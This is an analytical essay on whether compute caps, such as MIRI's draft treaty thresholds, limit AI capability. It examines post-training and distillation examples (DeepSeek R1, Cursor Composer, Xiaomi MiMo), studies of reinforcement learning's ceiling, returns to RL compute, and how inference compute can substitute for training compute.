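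- A second round of reinforcement learning added little in maths but a lot on tests of what users prefer. On one of them, AlpacaEval, R1 went from 62.1% to 87.6%.

Training R1 took 41,000 chip-hours, and creating its fine-tuning data took another 5,000. The 101,000 chip-hours spent on R1-Zero should also count, because R1 learned from R1-Zero's output. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, which cost $294,000. Reinforcement learning produced most of the reasoning, but fine-tuning made it usable, so counting only reinforcement-learning compute leaves out part of what made R1 better than V3.

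DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and some of the questions may have leaked into the training data. It removed passages that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question, but Guo and colleagues admit that this method cannot catch paraphrases. Leaks are less likely to have affected the CNMO result, because V3's training data ends in July 2024, before the competition took place. R1 scored 36 points higher than V3 on CNMO, nearly as large a gain as on AIME. A week after its release, R1 also tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two anonymous answers.

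V3's base may have been unusually well suited to this training. Its pretraining data included a lot of maths and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this exposure helped the base produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to build on. The same training might add less to a base without such data.

DeepSeek's later releases, R1-0528, V3.1 and V3.2, are a less clean experiment. R1-0528 added more post-training to the same base as R1. For V3.1, DeepSeek first pretrained the V3 base further on long texts, and for V3.2 it trained the model again to use a way of relating distant tokens that takes less compute. Higher scores from V3.1 onwards may therefore partly reflect the extra pretraining. Under MIRI's draft, all of this further training would count as post-training.

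Western developers have described a similar pattern in less detail. According to Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. The same article reports that a second version of the open model OLMoE Instruct raised its average score from 35 to 48 with most of the pretraining unchanged. The article counts some of the high-quality data used at the end of pretraining as post-training, so this base model was not strictly frozen either.

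### Other companies' open weights

A cap also has to account for firms that improve models they did not pretrain. DeepSeek did this when it fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series on the 800,000 examples it had used for R1. Guo and colleagues report that these "distilled" models reason better than the original chat versions.

This required very little compute. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, for 4.3 billion in total, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. For the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, the standard formula from the EU guidelines gives 4 to 5×10^21 FLOP, about half of MIRI's monitoring threshold. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, could do this training in under four days at full speed, or in about two weeks at a more realistic 30% of that speed. Generating the examples took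 a similar amount of compute, but anyone with R1's weights can generate more.

Nvidia combined the two methods to train Llama-Nemotron Ultra. It started from a model derived from Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tuned it partly on DeepSeek-R1's output, and then used 140,000 H100-hours for reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, the resulting model had benchmark scores comparable to those of R1 and o1. The reinforcement learning took 1 to 1.5×10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the 4×10^25 FLOP that Meta had used for pretraining. This percentage understates the compute needed to reach the same level without R1's output.

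Phi-4-reasoning is an extreme example. Microsoft fine-tuned its own Phi-4 on data from OpenAI's o3-mini, then ran just 90 steps of reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI estimates took about 4×10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI still calls the model's scores impressive. Because so much of its performance came from the fine-tuning data, the score of a finished reasoning model is a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning its developer did.

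Cursor's models, by contrast, tend towards very large additions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes continued pretraining on a mix of data that emphasises code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. The starting point was Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which confirmed this in a message that Willison (2026) quotes. The extra pretraining changed the base model before reinforcement learning began, and this seems to have mattered, since Rush reports that lower prediction error after continued pretraining led to better results from reinforcement learning.

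Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, built from the same Kimi checkpoint. handyai's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter, states that 85% of the model's total compute went on Cursor's own training. If the other 15% is Moonshot's, Cursor added about 5.7 times the compute used to train the original model, far above the European Commission's one-third test. If we assume, for illustration, that Kimi K2.5 took as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, Cursor's share would be 1.7×10^25 FLOP, or 170 times MIRI's post-training limit.

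A cap on pretraining alone would have to specify whether continued pretraining counts. Cursor's continued pretraining uses the same kind of calculation as ordinary pretraining, but it starts from weights that someone else trained. If the cap covered only the original run, none of Cursor's compute would count toward it.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding-agent index and first on a set of hard software tasks, both measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These rankings are independent evidence that the product is good, but weaker evidence of how much training added, because they compare Composer 2.5 with its rivals rather than with Kimi K2.5 in the same scaffold.

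The most recent large example is MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open-weights model that Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, released in September 2026. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team and is a listed contributor to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, said the training was probably the largest single reinforcement learning run in open source so far (凤凰网, *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7*, 2026). Artificial Analysis gave the model 46 points on its general index, the highest score for any open-weights model at the time (Franzen, *'Better than DeepSeek'*, 2026).

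Luo ranks the run but does not state its FLOP, and the score of 46 includes whatever the base model contributed. For scale, The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks* reports that the previous version, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, has 42 billion active parameters and was trained on 27 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.8×10^24 FLOP. For a base of that size, MIRI's post-training limit would be only 1.5% of the pretraining compute.

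The draft would therefore bear hardest on the companies that are now spending most on reinforcement learning, while cheap copying of an existing reasoning model would pass beneath it:

| Model and developer | Starting weights | Added compute | Result, and who measured it | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Microsoft's Phi-4 | About 4×10^19 FLOP of reinforcement learning, plus fine-tuning | "Impressive" benchmark scores, in Epoch AI's judgement | Reinforcement learning needs no permission |
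| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (DeepSeek) | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 4 to 5×10^21 FLOP of fine-tuning | Better reasoning than the original, in DeepSeek's tests | No permission needed |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 1 to 1.5×10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, plus fine-tuning | Comparable to R1 and o1, according to Epoch AI | At or above the ban |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 85% of the total, according to handyai | Third on a coding-agent index from Artificial Analysis | Banned if the base took more than 2×10^22 FLOP |
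| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | Xiaomi's own base | Probably the largest open reinforcement-learning run, according to Luo | 46 on Artificial Analysis's general index | Banned if the run exceeded Nvidia's, as Luo's claim implies |

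## Is there a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can add?

Cursor and Xiaomi probably put far more compute into reinforcement learning than DeepSeek put into R1-Zero. Two limits could keep that extra compute from adding much more ability. Reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities the base model already has, in which case a cap on pretraining would indirectly limit reinforcement learning too. The gains from more compute may also level off, however good the base model is.

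### Does training only find what is already there?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can add. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A single attempt per problem shows how reliable a model is, while hundreds of attempts show which problems it can solve at all. If the training taught new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead as k grows.

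For each problem, Yue and colleagues sampled n answers, counted the number c that were correct, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k),

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the sample are all wrong.

The tests covered maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

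More training widened the gap. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from a maths collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on others from the same collection:

| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

An invented example with two problems shows how both columns can be true. The base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 5% of the time, so its average pass@1 is 12.5%. With 64 attempts, it almost always solves A and solves B 96% of the time. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%.

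Wrong reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, so lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

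Their stronger conclusion, that the training solves no new problems, goes slightly beyond their data. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. But in a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not. A model trained with one of the six algorithms they compared also scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts, 69.7% to 69.1%. A later replication in *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, but on a test of 30 problems that is a difference of one problem.

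The training method gives some reason to expect a limit of this kind. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^16.

That is 81% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 1%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%, so most of the learning comes from problems the model can already solve fairly often. Yue and colleagues add that there are far too many possible texts to explore blindly, so the model mostly tries what pretraining has made likely. Systems that learned Go from scratch had far fewer possible moves to explore.

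Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning scored well above its own base model at every k. A developer under a pretraining cap could therefore gain abilities by distilling an existing stronger model, even if reinforcement learning alone could not produce them.

### Problems the base model almost never solves

Nvidia's ProRL project trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes this extended training as uncovering solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

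*The Invisible Leash* (2025) uses pass@k to compare the ProRL model with its base model. Some tests used graph colouring, in which the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour.

| Problem set | Base model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | With more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 100% | Base reaches 100% at 64 |
| Hard | 12% | 96% | Base reaches 100% at 2,048 |
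| 15 points | 10% | 100% | Base reaches 100% at 512 |
| 20 points | 0% | 88% | At 4 attempts, base has 0.1% and ProRL 98% |

By Yue and colleagues' test, training added nothing new for networks of 15 points, because the base model can solve them within 512 attempts. For networks of 20 points, the base model scores close to zero. Its score of 0.1% in four attempts suggests roughly one success in 4,000 attempts, so whether ProRL's ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. For anyone using the model, an ability that appears once in 4,000 attempts is practically absent.

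Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can also add new skills by teaching a model to combine basic ones it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) disputes how general this result is, using chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but brought no improvement when it had included only single problems, even though the model had every basic skill it needed.

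Other experiments also suggest that a model needs some practice at combining skills:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate maths skills. They often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed when a problem required two together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained on two-part problems and tested on three-part ones. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one.
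- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models handled more numbers than they had practised with and built expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures stayed difficult.

These results are consistent with each other if reinforcement learning can extend a skill the model already has but seldom creates a new one. It could still add a lot of capability, because many hard tasks are long combinations of familiar steps.

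### Testing the two views against each other

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 maths problems and compared scores with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues' crossover was the most common result, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, which the Qwen base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

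Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods Qwen used before and after training, in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of distinct methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers. This is weak evidence that those methods were new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers.

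In their mathematical model, reweighting alone can widen the range of solved problems. Suppose the base model picks a working method once in 10,000 attempts and training raises that to once in 100. The chance of success within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the model has learned no new method. The chance falls when training favours methods that a particular problem does not need.

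The order of training also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model. When the model was first fine-tuned on correct solutions to the same questions, the fine-tuning raised pass@32 and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. Some of the apparent ceiling may therefore come from what developers do just before reinforcement learning.

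*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during training, but as training continued, it lost the ability to solve other problems, which offset more and more of the gain. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sequence in a trillion-parameter model, with an early phase of discovery followed by a long phase of sharpening. If this order is typical, longer training on the same material mostly improves reliability.

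For agents, *KARL* (2026) reports a clearer advance. After three rounds of training, the best of the trained model's two attempts scored higher than the best of the base model's 16. Sixteen attempts is a fairly weak test, though, because Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds to match the trained models.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives the most precise account of what reinforcement learning changes. It had a base model write answers, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Making the base model favour its own most likely answers did not consistently recover the gain on AIME. The training therefore seems to teach a small number of important decisions that the base model already has the skill to carry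 out.

Reinforcement learning can add some capability, since several experiments found problems that only the model trained with it could solve in a reasonable number of attempts. The base model still strongly influences the results, so a cap on pretraining would make reinforcement learning less productive but would not put a fixed limit on what it can add.

### Why elicitation alone would matter

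Even if reinforcement learning only made existing abilities reliable, the practical effect could be large. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any one of k sampled answers is correct, even if hundreds of others are wrong. With an answer key, it's easy to find the correct one, but someone who asks for a business plan or a diagnosis usually can't tell which answer is right.

Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. If an agent must complete 20 steps without an error and gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes 12% of its tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes 82%, but an evaluator who tested only single steps would measure an improvement of just nine percentage points.

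The same applies to stored facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on factual questions before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models had a large advantage with up to 64 attempts, but this advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The training had mostly made it easy for the models to recall facts that were already stored in the base model but hard to retrieve.

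There is also plenty of capability left for reinforcement learning to elicit. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's pass@1 was still about 40 points below the base model's pass@256 after 450 steps. A regulator therefore can't tell much from a model's ordinary score about what somebody could get from it with further training. Its score over hundreds of attempts would be a better guide to the risk, at least on tasks whose answers a program can check.

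### Do the returns to compute flatten?

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large study of how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here R is the share of answers that are correct after training with compute C, and R0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

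Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. After 10,000 GPU-hours it scores 40%. Ten times as much compute takes it to 56%. Another tenfold increase, which requires 900,000 more GPU-hours, adds less than four points and takes it to just under 60%.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips for the whole study. Their largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. If each GPU peaks at about 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second and the run achieved 30% of that, it took about 2.7×10^23 FLOP. MIRI's draft would ban a run of that size, even on such a small model.

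Some design choices changed the ceiling, while others mostly changed how quickly the model approached it:

| Choice | Effect that Khatri and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in early tests |
| Different formula for adjusting the weights | Raised the ceiling by a large margin in early tests |
| Longer answers, from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Slower start, higher ceiling |
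| More answers per training step | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Generating answers and updating weights at the same time | Mostly speed |
| How the training averages errors and scales rewards | Mostly speed |

The first two effects nearly disappeared when Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their final recipe, so several improvements probably addressed the same weakness. Their curve also applies only to a fixed model and fixed training data, and they fitted it to results on 1,000 held-out questions from the same collection the model trained on. A plateau on such a curve can mean that this recipe has stopped improving the model on these questions, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning has reached its limit.

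Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Tang and colleagues likewise found that their trillion-parameter model learned from fewer examples and reached a higher level than one with 104 billion parameters. A cap on pretraining would therefore lower the level that reinforcement learning can reach and increase the compute and examples needed to reach it.

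It is hard to tell from a normal run whether performance plateaus at all. Cheng and colleagues fitted their results both to the S-shaped curve and to a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. When the researchers extended training to nearly twice the compute, the results for the model trained on maths alone followed the straight line more closely, while those for the model trained on maths and programming bent towards a plateau.

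### Training longer or thinking longer?

A sceptical argument from October 2025 is that gains from reinforcement learning do follow the straight line, but its slope is shallow. The evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's AIME score against compute on a logarithmic scale covering a factor of about 100. One hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

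On a logarithmic scale of compute, performance rises about half as steeply with reinforcement-learning training as with inference, so multiplying training compute by x helps about as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of x. A 10-fold increase in training is equivalent to about a 3-fold increase in inference, and a 10,000-fold increase to about a 100-fold one. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this rule, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

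On this reading, most of the early gain from reasoning models came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which training had made useful, and less came from better answers of the same length. In Epoch AI's comparison of Claude models, the split was more even, so the proportions may differ between developers.

The early gains nevertheless took little extra compute because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. If o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to the compute used for pretraining, a tenfold increase for o3 would bring that to only 10%. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. By this argument's estimate, matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which nobody could afford.

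Critics raised several objections:

- Longer thinking also has a plateau, and reinforcement learning raises it. An ordinary model may never match a reasoning model, however long it thinks, so comparing the slopes in the middle of the curves misses part of what training does.
- Longer answers could explain the shallow slope. If answers grow in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, and 100 times more compute buys only ten times more steps. Developers could limit answer length or improve the training data.
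- Some skills are almost absent from the text used in pretraining. A developer may have to teach them through reinforcement learning, so an exchange rate from a maths competition says little about their value.
- The million-fold figure multiplies two uncertain conversions. It assumes that 100 times more training is worth 1,000 times more inference, then applies the square-root rule to that.

The square-root rule is a fair summary of OpenAI's AIME results, but the million-fold estimate extends it far beyond any published run. The rule's implications for smaller increases are more relevant to a cap. If MIRI's draft stopped a developer from increasing reinforcement learning 100-fold, the rule implies that the developer could make up the loss with ten times more inference compute, which the draft does not restrict. This would work only until longer thinking stopped improving results, and the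 developer would need the extra compute every time the model ran.

### How fast has reasoning compute grown?

OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1 and came out four months later. Epoch AI took this as a sign that compute for reasoning training might be growing tenfold every three to five months. In 2025 it forecast that, at that rate, reasoning training would reach the frontier of total training compute by about 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

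Tenfold growth every four months compounds to a factor of 1,000 a year. By the square-root rule, that is equivalent to increasing inference compute about 32 times, while fourfold growth is equivalent to only doubling it.

At least one developer seems to have closed the gap between reinforcement learning and pretraining compute early. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to the leap from o1 to o3. Cursor's 85% share for its own training on Composer 2.5 is further evidence, although it includes continued pretraining. These cases support the forecast that the gap would close quickly. They don't establish that other leading developers closed it at the same time, or that progress slowed once they had.

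The forecast also started from Epoch AI's doubtful estimate of one-fifth for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's share at 3.75%, close to the figure from DeepSeek's chip-hours. With tenfold growth every four months, a lower starting point would delay the meeting by only two or three months.

MIRI's draft would stop this growth very early. A run at the draft's post-training limit would cost around $200,000 at the price Epoch AI uses for DeepSeek-V3. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were working to raise their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which is at least a thousand times as much.

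### Will developers run out of tasks?

More compute helps only if the model still has suitable problems to learn from. Epoch AI warned that the supply of these problems is limited, and that developers may struggle to find, write or generate enough varied ones. Developers may also have to run many experiments to discover which problems and rewards work, so counting only the final run can understate the compute used.

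A model also learns nothing more from a training problem once it answers correctly every time. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem once the model got it right at least 90% of the time, which improved results in their early tests. They used additional compute to go through the same set of about 53,000 problems again. As a model improves, its developer needs harder problems that the model can still sometimes solve.

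Chaining existing problems together is one easy way to make new training problems. *Composition-RL* makes longer problems by having the second part depend on the answer to the first, and a program can still check the final result. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on the separate skills was not always enough for combined tasks. It recommends that developers prioritize tasks with several checkable steps over isolated drills.

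Puzzles are even easier to supply, because a computer can generate endless Countdown or graph-colouring problems and check every answer. But a model that masters them may not improve at anything else. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma the same maths training, and on many tasks outside maths one model improved while the other got worse. Epoch AI considered it highly uncertain how well reasoning training would carry over to less clearly defined work.

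Environments for agents are harder to make because the developer has to build the setting as well as write the question. This takes mostly engineering work and expert knowledge, so developers could keep building environments under a training-run cap. They could use them in smaller runs that the cap allows, or save them for larger runs if the cap were lifted.

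## How much capability does extra inference compute buy?

A developer who has reached a training limit can still use more compute to run its models, and none of the caps compared earlier restricts that. The extra compute can improve answers a lot where a computer can check them, but much less where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. A given model's answers also often stop improving at some point, however much compute its user adds.

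### Four ways to spend it

**Longer reasoning.** DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7.4×10^10 FLOP for each token it writes. Writing 10,000 tokens of working before it answers takes 10,000 times as much computation, and each step can build on the earlier ones. The model can split a problem into parts, detect a mistake and start again. The steps must run in sequence, so this method takes time as well as money.

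**Many attempts with a vote.** The model answers the same question many times, and a program picks the most common final answer. Voting needs no answer key, but it only helps when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority of 101 attempts will be right 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 2%.

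A model can attempt a problem many times while a program or another model tests each attempt and keeps one that passes. Software tests can check code, and a proof checker can check mathematics. A good checker can pick out a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, which a majority vote among the attempts would discard.

In **test-time training**, the developer makes practice problems from the one it wants to solve, such as easier or slightly altered versions. It briefly trains the model on them, then uses the adjusted weights on the original problem. It can discard those weights afterwards.

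Test-time training and long reasoning would look the same to a customer waiting for an answer, but a cap might apply to them very differently. Under MIRI's draft treaty, even a brief update for a single question counts as a training run because it changes the model's parameters. A cap on all training would also count the update, and would forbid it for a model already past the limit. A cap on pretraining alone would not count it.

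In practice, MIRI's draft would rarely stop a developer from adapting a model to a single problem. Suppose a developer adapts DeepSeek-V3 this way by generating 16 answers of 10,000 tokens to each of 1,000 practice problems and training on all of them. At about 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token generated and trained on, this takes 4.7×10^19 FLOP, about 1/200 of the amount at which monitoring begins. Doing the same for 10,000 problems would take 4.7×10^23 FLOP, well over the post-training limit, but the draft counts each run separately, so none would need permission.

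### What are repeated attempts worth?

The formula given earlier for a group of 16 answers works for any number k of independent attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

where p is the chance of success on each one. With p at 1% and k at 100, the chance that all the attempts fail is 0.99^100, or 37%, so pass@100 is about 63%. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 looks quite capable after 100 tries. With 500 tries it succeeds more than 99% of the time.

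This formula applies to a single problem. Using a model's average score as p for a whole set of problems overstates the gain, because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time, another 1%, another 0.1% and another never. Each tenfold increase in attempts makes the model likely to solve roughly one more problem, until it has solved all but the fourth.

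Giving a model more attempts at each problem can raise the share it solves, but the gains sometimes level off. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, reports that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over four orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, 32 times. Each doubling of attempts added less than the one before, and the share solved seemed to level off below 50%.

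Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the user takes the first answer that passes, the chance that it is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

| Model's success rate per attempt | Accepted answers that are right, if the checker passes 1% of wrong ones | If it passes 0.1% of wrong ones |
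|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

This formula does not include the number of attempts, so more attempts make it more likely that something passes, but not that an accepted answer is right. In the example with 100 attempts and a 1% success rate, a checker that wrongly passes 1% of bad answers reduces the chance of ending up with a right answer from 63% to about 44%, and more attempts cannot raise it above about 50%. The harder the problem, the better the checker has to be, which is why large-scale sampling has done best in programming and formal mathematics.

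### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that if inference compute can replace training compute, somebody could train a model below a regulatory limit on training compute, then use enough inference compute to make it perform like a model trained far above the limit. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, calls this a "threshold decoupling gap".

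An earlier version of Ord's essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference.

In the example, this gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or nearly 10^27 FLOP. The MIRI draft's limit is also 10^24 FLOP, so if the rule held that far, a model the draft permits could perform like one trained with compute well above the old American reporting threshold.

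Ord acknowledges that many current techniques reach a plateau that more inference can't raise, and that raising it takes substantial research, though he notes that developers have been doing so. On a set of abstract puzzles, performance kept improving up to OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much inference compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. But the comparison covers several models, and o3 had more training than the others, so it doesn't show that a single model can make good use of a 10,000-fold increase.

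Between February and October 2025, Ord softened his conclusion from inference scaling "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds to complicating it. He now says that thresholds need not be abandoned, partly because models with more training also benefit from inference and will probably remain the most capable. This is a good defence of a reporting threshold, which only has to pick out the leading models. It is a weaker defence of a prohibition, which is meant to keep every model below a dangerous level. If a capped model can reach that level with enough inference, it hardly matters that a larger model would have needed less inference to do so.

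### How much inference replaces how much training?

Ord took his rule partly from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). Villalobos and Atkinson studied how much training compute a developer could save by using more at inference to reach the same performance. They covered several techniques, including repeated sampling, chain of thought and the tree search used by game-playing programs.

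| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

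Only the last row covers Ord's thousandfold jump, and Villalobos and Atkinson had seen it only in coding problems and formal proofs, where it still took 10 to 100 times more inference compute than Ord's example assumes. Where answers were hard to check, repeated sampling could cut training compute by at most a factor of 10, using about 28 times the inference compute. Combining techniques might cut training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but they doubted that combining more than two would help further, because the techniques often fix the same weaknesses.

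The July 2023 figures predate the first reasoning models. Their baseline was a model like GPT-4, which answered more or less at once and so could improve a lot by thinking longer. Today's reasoning models already get some of that improvement by default, but reinforcement learning has also made long reasoning more productive, as o1's competition scores showed. The 2023 figures therefore give a rough idea of the exchange rate between training and inference compute, but they are a poor guide to where today's models stop improving.

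### A test against MIRI's thresholds

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026), a fellow on MIRI's technical governance programme, tried to settle the matter with newer data. He combined benchmark scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He used four main benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the AIME 2025 maths competition, a test of reasoning over long documents, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects. He sorted the results into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

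The average score rose with token use and then flattened in every half-year of releases he examined. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they reached their best score at a larger token budget than older models did. But the rate of improvement per token showed no consistent trend, and models with more training compute did better at any given token budget.

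From this he concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute costs about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference. That would match Ord's rule almost exactly, since 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43. The figure comes from GPQA Diamond, where he reports that models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Those counts don't give 1.4, however:

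log10(1,600,000 / 111,300) = log10(14.4) = 1.16.

A value of 1.4 would mean 25 times the tokens, or about 2.8 million. Ruiloba Portilla doesn't explain the difference, so 1.2 is the safer reading of his published numbers. Both values fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range for ordinary tasks.

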